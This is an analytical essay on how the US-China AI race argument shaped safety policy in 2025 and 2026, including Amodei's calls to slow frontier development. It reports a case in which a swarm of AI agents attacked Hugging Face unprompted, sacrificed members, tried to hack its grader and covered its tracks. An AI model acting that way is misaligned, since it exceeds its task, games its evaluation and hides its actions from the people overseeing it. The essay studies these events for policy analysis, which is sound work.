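The Space Race is a poor example for Lehane's case. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA launched no crews for 20 months while it made the spacecraft safer, and it still landed people on the Moon first. California enacted SB 53 soon after Lehane made his argument, although that law mainly requires disclosure and is milder than SB 1047.

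### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 8,700 submissions. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, according to Transformer. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

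The safety rules at stake were state laws. OpenAI wanted the federal government to override those that risked "undermining America's leadership position", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Google asked for much the same, according to TechTarget. State legislatures were then considering more than 781 AI bills, which covered far more than catastrophic risk. A 2024 Colorado law, for example, is about discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and education.

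The administration's plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, says in its first line that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI rules, though it also supports research on controlling AI and federal tests for national security risks.

OpenAI therefore got much of what it wanted, but the administration had probably made up its mind already. TechTarget summarized the administration's request as seeking ways to support American dominance "without excessive regulation". Trump had also revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, so R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason for his decision, although David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed Trump was right.

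Some officials may have favored deregulation regardless of the race with China. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. So the plan is good evidence that the race narrative accompanied deregulation in Washington, but not that it caused it.

The plan may have had a clearer effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it appeared. A Chinese participant there said its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) had given a similar warning in April, that China might cut corners on safety if American leadership in AI looked like a threat to the Communist Party's rule. One remark at a conference is weak evidence,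 but competition among American companies would not produce this effect.

### The executive order of 2026

The best evidence that the China argument changed a safety measure comes from May 2026. In April, Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This alarmed officials in an administration that had mostly opposed regulation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). They drafted an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary vetting, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

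On May 21, the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China", Trump told reporters, and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks raised concerns that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls.

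Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. Its main change was to give the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90. Like the draft, the Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using the section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the revision "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but he thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

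The argument therefore probably helped cut the government's early access to each model by up to 60 days. That time could be valuable, because the government and its partners would use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. But developers could refuse to take part under either version.

There are other explanations for the delay. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". Several chief executives couldn't get to the signing at such short notice, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted a window of only 14 days, possibly for commercial reasons alone.

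The episode also shows the limits of the argument. The administration had put beating China first, but it still adopted a form of model review after seeing what Mythos could do. According to press reports that Kahn cites, it had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model. One stated aim of the order was to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, so the rivalry was a reason for caution as well as for speed.

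So the effects on individual rules look modest, but they could be larger than these cases suggest, because officials may not have proposed rules they expected to be defeated.

### What safety rules would cost

The China argument could be sound even if it changed few decisions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, tested it in late 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He agreed that it was important for the United States to stay ahead, and asked how much safety rules would reduce its lead.

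Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. He then looked at the rules that AI safety groups were asking for, mainly SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer was yes.

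He estimated the cost in four steps:

- METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so it might spend $25 million.
- OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%.
- People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in total.
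- The next demands from safety groups, such as outside audits and ways to track the location of chips, might add another 1%.

If training costs rise by 2%, a budget that would have trained a model 10 times as big as China's best will instead train one about 9.8 times as big (10 ÷ 1.02).

This can be converted into time. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, and every doubling of compute is worth as much time as any other, then a proportional cost increase of x uses up a fraction log₁₀(1 + x) of that lead. A 2% increase uses up 0.0086 of it, or about three to six days.

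| Increase in training costs | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 20% | 8.3 times | 4–8 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4–7 months |

Alexander's figures are guesses, and he favors the rules. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the United States would lose only a month or two. The result also doesn't depend much on his estimate of the lead, which is longer than most measured gaps between released models. If better algorithms cut costs fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, they would offset a 2% increase in about five days.

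Selling China advanced chips would shrink the lead far more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales could cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about twofold in 2026. He thought it odd that Sacks opposed safety rules for fear of China while trying to loosen the limits on chip sales.

Alexander also argued that safety rules might help the United States compete. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle. He added that a small AI disaster could lead to rules passed in a panic, which would cost much more than these. He conceded that laws about everyday uses of AI, such as Colorado's, might do more harm to American competitiveness, because they burden schools and small businesses, and China hopes to win by using AI widely.

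### Why a pause is different

The best reply to Alexander is that a test causes little delay only if the model passes. Developers test models so that they can stop if the results are bad, and stopping would delay them far more than testing does. If a test has a 10% chance of leading to a six-month halt and otherwise causes no delay, the average delay is about 18 days, at least three times what Alexander estimated for all the rules together.

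A general pause would reduce the US lead even more. If the United States alone stopped training new models for six months, it would lose a quarter to a half of the lead Alexander assumed. If it were only three months ahead, it would fall behind.

Alexander answers that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. That is true of groups such as Pause AI, which calls for an international treaty, but his answer doesn't help anyone who wants the United States to stop first. He also accepts that competition with China would become a relevant objection if governments considered much stricter rules after China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

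Delaying a release slows AI development less than halting research does. Under the draft order of May 2026, a company could have kept using its new model internally, and training the next one, while the government examined it. Frazier and Rozenshtein call the 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. But the United States would not have lost 90 days of technical progress. Chinese developers who distill American models might also have had to wait longer for access to them.

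Competition with China is therefore a weak objection to laws like SB 53 but a fairly strong one to a long pause by the United States alone. Lobbyists mostly raised it against testing and disclosure requirements, where it is weakest.

### Competition at home

Companies also have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to China. Reporting for the book *Empire of AI*, summarised by Slashdot, describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. The board had also learned of a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols. The account doesn't establish why this happened, but Chinese models were well behind at the time, so any pressure from competitors probably came from other American companies.

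OpenAI's safety policy, as published in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause covers Chinese and American developers alike, but OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were two American companies, Google and Anthropic.

In 2026, the first challenge to Anthropic's caution over Mythos also came from an American company. By May, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Kahn reports that OpenAI also limited access to its model, but less tightly than Anthropic did. OpenAI was also the company that released ChatGPT in 2022, when Anthropic held back its first Claude model.

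The known shortcuts inside companies are therefore more consistent with domestic competition than with competition with China. People mention China mostly when arguing about what governments should require. Of the changes in these cases, only the shorter window in the 2026 order has a reasonably clear link to the race with China.

But these two kinds of competition reinforce each other. Requiring every company to test its models is an obvious remedy for a race between American companies, because careful companies then lose no ground to the others. When fear of China blocks such a law, the domestic race continues, and both kinds of competition contribute to the harm that follows. The 2026 order is an example. A mandatory review would have put all American developers in the same position, but Sacks feared a mandatory system.

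Without the rivalry, companies would still have lobbied against regulation and might well have won, since the veto of SB 1047 suggests that they had enough other arguments. But they would have lacked a very effective argument in Washington, where, according to Samm Sacks, it is an "open secret" that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Voters were not the main obstacle to regulation. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release.

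### Believing the argument and profiting from it

Many people who used the China argument probably believed it, and Transformer accepts that some of them had legitimate concerns. Sincere belief is hard to separate from financial interest, because someone who runs an American AI company can easily come to think its success is good for the country.

People who stick to the argument when it hurts their own business are more likely to believe it. Amodei said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", as quoted in Axios. NonZero Newsletter considers his hawkishness more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. But Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and it competes with the Chinese companies that want to buy them, so opposing the sales does little harm to its business. Nvidia, which does sell chips, has called the export controls "misguided".

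Supporting the draft order of May 2026 could have hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more, since the review might have delayed their models by three months. OpenAI had said since 2024 that it wanted federal rules instead of state ones, so its support was consistent. Still, a voluntary federal review would have burdened it much less than the liability that California had proposed. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

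## September to December 2026: laboratory heads call for slower progress

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by that evening the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it. American companies had spent years telling the US government that regulation would help China. Amodei still worried about China and wanted the United States to lead, but he now thought AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up.

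### What happened over the summer

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from the companies, which know their own research best but also gain when people think their technology is powerful.

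His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the attacks were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. The agents also covered their tracks, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*.

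The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but the timetable is Amodei's own guess.

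Neither reason had much to do with China. The agents belonged to an American company, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. China mattered to his argument because it limited how far American companies could slow down.

The public was already alarmed when the essay appeared. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reported that the post had 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that people there really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within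 a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Mok points out that such percentages are subjective, so they may mostly reinforce what people already believe. Amodei did not mention the resignation among his reasons, but it probably brought a much larger audience to the essay he published four days later.

### The three-step plan

Amodei argued that slower progress would give researchers more time to study alignment. He compared studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could examine these problems directly. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

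This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but governments could have used the time in 2023 to start building institutions and negotiating with each other. The American lead over China was also larger then, so a delay would have done less harm.

Amodei wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they do. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

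- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team from an outside group, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
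- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thought verification depended on the evaluators, because without them a company's rivals can't tell whether it is slowing down. An agreement with China would require a similar arrangement inside Chinese laboratories, which would be much harder to achieve.

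The US government had already shown that it could hold companies back. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Those measures restricted the sale of models, but Amodei also wanted to slow the research that produces them.

### The American lead as a limit

Amodei thought any slowdown in the democracies had to be "limited by the lead" their companies held over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would "pull ahead". Shultz (2026) quotes the "limited by the lead" passage and criticises it in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

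He gave two reasons to fear that. Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing", and even if they avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. Days earlier, Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

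Suppose, for example, that American companies are six months ahead and China keeps up its present speed. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of their speed, China draws level after 24 months. The Americans have then made 18 months' progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they slow to half speed, China draws level after 12 months, and the Americans have again gained six months. Slowing more gently spreads the same delay over a longer period.

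Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 fall between three and ten months. Amodei wanted a year or two, which would fit within his own limit only if the United States had a larger lead or China slowed down too. This is why, in an essay about slowing down, he also called for an end to sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and stronger security at AI companies. He thought these steps would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik International's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

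The limit may be looser than the arithmetic suggests, because Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models and Chinese companies have far less compute. But theft could eliminate the American lead.

### What changed since 2024

In 2024, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to build AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority. The table compares that position and his early 2025 statements with what he wrote in late 2026.

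| | 2024 and early 2025 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Democracies should scale up AI quickly | They should slow down, by no more than their lead |
| Who should be ahead | Democracies | Democracies |
| Chips for China | Block them | Block them |
| What a lead is for | Military superiority and a better bargaining position | Security against China, and time for safety work |
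| A slowdown that includes China | Hard to imagine | Necessary for global pacing, but difficult to verify |

Amodei's views on chips hardly changed. In January 2025, he and Matthew Pottinger, who had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to secure "a historic advantage" for the United States and the free world (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

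His view of slowing down changed much later. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed. In January 2026 he still thought slowing AI was basically impossible, Puel writes, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

By June, Amodei was moving towards stronger regulation. In an essay on AI policy, he wrote that transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs were "not enough", though they had previously seemed like all that was possible. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills had alarmed the White House, had made AI's power and risks undeniable. But he still wanted a coalition of democracies that shared supply chains and denied them to adversaries. The Decoder compared the essay's reasoning to Cold War logic.

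In 2026 he changed his mind about slowing down, but he still believed that authoritarian states must not get ahead. In January he treated that belief as a reason not to slow down at all, but by September he treated it only as a limit on how much to slow down.

### The other laboratory heads

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

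Parekh also counts Microsoft's chief executive among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

These replies matter because domestic competition had been one of the main obstacles to slowing down. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, public statements give each company more reason to expect restraint from the others. But a company gives up very little by agreeing that progress should slow. The only definite promise that day was about evaluators, who can observe a company's pace but can't make it slow down.

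Mok thought the executives' concern was probably real but warned that they also had financial, competitive and political reasons for voicing it. The two leading companies, for example, made different choices about going public. Altman said that OpenAI would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

### A gift to China?

From the hawkish side, Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first and producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. China is already ahead in open-weight models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks that inspections, tests and a requirement that owners be able to withdraw a model would cripple American open-weight models,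 because owners cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Leavy has a point about open-weight models if the rules apply to all of them. But China took the lead in downloads before Amodei proposed anything, and having the most popular free model is mainly a commercial and diplomatic advantage that would not bring a country much closer to superintelligence.

On superintelligence, Amodei's limit is meant to address this worry, since American companies would stop slowing down before China overtook them. But the limit works only if someone can measure their lead accurately. If American companies thought they were ten months ahead but were only three months ahead, they could fall behind before they noticed.

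### Does the essay keep the race going?

Other critics thought Amodei was too hostile to China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or wider use of AI. A country also needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers before a better model gives it better drones.

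This is a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead in models would let anyone dominate the world. China could still be dangerous, because a country with more factories might turn an equally good model into more weapons.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. That criticism is less convincing, because Amodei fears both that Chinese developers will lose control of their AI and that, if they keep control, China will use it for conquest.

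China's possible reaction is a more serious problem. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about preventive war, and the warning applies to the larger lead that Amodei wants.

Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about alignment. The claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" misalignment also looks weak, since the same essay discusses the Hugging Face attacks. Shultz adds that distillation is a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. It is plausibly both, because it takes customers from Anthropic and also shortens the American lead over China, and the size of that lead limits any American slowdown.

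In a CBS interview after the essay, Amodei called his position on China "hawkish". According to Shultz, the only agreement Amodei would call probably possible was a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

Several Chinese commentators also objected in an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, republished by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. A state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese experts generally think. But Amodei's third step needs China's agreement, so it matters if people there think he only wants to hold their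 country back.

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that the United States needed to make China "properly scared" of AI as well. The mathematical models of a moratorium support this, though evidence would probably persuade Chinese leaders more easily than warnings from an American company that wants to restrict China's access to chips.

### Who would control the pace?

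Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives add to the danger but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. In a summary of the argument, Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited in by a company have no such power.

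The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown could help whichever company is ahead when it begins, especially if new rules make it hard for others to catch up, but it would also delay that company's next product. Whether the plan would make AI safer doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

Karpf's point about penalties is hard to dispute. Amodei partly addressed it in his next essay, where he asked for a law.

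### The second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also wanted a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and wider rules on pacing.

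Under the speed limit, a company that finished training a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, while still allowing companies to use AI for research.

Amodei again rejected a complete halt to AI development. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he wrote. He also wanted AI's benefits and thought AI could be built safely, though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He still supported both export controls and talks with China.

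Anthropic also delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to expect the measures to cost the company much.

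### How much time the measures buy

The next day, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The group adds a measure to the model and looks at how much later AI reaches certain milestones, such as fully automating AI research and, after that, being able to do nearly all white-collar work. The results are medians of wide ranges.

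The effect is probably so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. During the six weeks, its researchers could still use existing models to find better algorithms for the next model. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each delay in research also delays later models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study the waiting periods separately:

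| Measure | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | AI research fully automated | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | AI research fully automated | 2 months |
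| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Any mistake in the model would affect both sets of results. If AI speeds up research less than assumed in the model, the pretraining delay might matter more, though a six-week delay to one AI model is unlikely to postpone anything by more than six weeks. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

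The pretraining delay was meant to do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic used the six weeks to improve its security, the next model could be harder to steal, even if it arrived only slightly later.

Still, none of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, companies would have to hold back each new model for about six months to postpone superintelligence by a year. The 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months. Some estimates put the American lead at only three or four months, so by Amodei's rule this wait is near the limit of what the United States could do alone.

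The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, thought the 14-day offer was absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

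Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He would also rather see limits on the compute that companies use for AI research than rules that block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it. Lifland expects making the risk very small to require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

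Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. This last resort is a lot like Amodei's current plan, so the two partly agree about what to do if China refuses to cooperate, but Lifland would take a larger risk to find out whether China will cooperate.

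### How many researchers changed their minds

No survey appears to have measured AI safety researchers' views on racing and slowing down both before and after the summer of 2026. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI experts disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but that survey covered AI researchers in general. The Delphi study of late 2025 did not measure support for a slowdown.

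The evidence for the shift therefore comes only from prominent people, and only some of them changed their minds. Amodei clearly did, but Grace and Tegmark had wanted to slow down for years, and Lifland's group had published its plan for an international slowdown in July. Some of the apparent change in the community is company heads moving towards positions that their critics already held.

The attention Coxon's resignation received is little evidence of how many researchers agreed with it. Researchers who share a fear of AI can also act on it differently. Coxon and Hubinger both thought that AI might kill everyone, but Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger believed the company was trying its best and stayed.

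## September to December 2026: what the two governments agreed

Amodei's plan ends with agreements between governments. In the ten weeks after he published it, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice and discussed AI both times. They agreed that their governments would talk about AI's risks and set up a channel for AI incidents. They did not agree to slow AI development, and neither appears to have asked the other to.

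### How officials answered the calls to slow down

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Trump had already said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Reuters for both men's remarks.

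Johnson was arguing against something Amodei had not proposed, since Amodei had rejected a halt too.

The Chinese government was no keener on the slowdown. Asked about it on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance.

Qi's article, published two days later in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, went further. The commentators it quotes think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that US officials wanted to preserve American dominance and that the companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

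Only Guo was speaking for the government. The others were quoted by a state newspaper and specialise in telecoms and trade rather than AI safety. They are right that Amodei wants to keep China behind, since he says so himself. But a company worried about losing its lead would normally speed up. Slowing down protects that lead only if the company can slow its competitors even more, so the theory depends on the chip controls working very well. Ma's prediction was slightly too cynical, because Anthropic did delay its next training run in November, though not by enough to help a competitor much.

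### The September summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The two countries had discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but those talks never became regular.

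Bessent used the trade talks to work on a channel for AI incidents. The United States proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). One advantage of leaving AI to the trade negotiators is that they meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either side could be tempted to withhold safety cooperation to get a better deal on something else.

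At the White House on September 24, Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but could "cooperate even more". He wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and said that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both governments recorded a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China expected the next exchange "in November 2026" and the United States "by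 November 2026".

The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call AI. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and it called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's list doesn't include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Trump likes the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He uses it for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so the name doesn't mean the governments plan to discuss AI far more capable than any human.

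Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

Still, the channel could help if, for example, a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and to help stop it. China could check part of their account against the power company's records.

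For this to work, the American company would have to discover the problem and tell its government quickly. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could give the same one. Someone would also have to answer the call, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused one from his American counterpart.

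China's list also records that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This item doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum might do as much as the AI channel to prevent a war that starts with a misread warning.

The US quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI.

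### The White House accord

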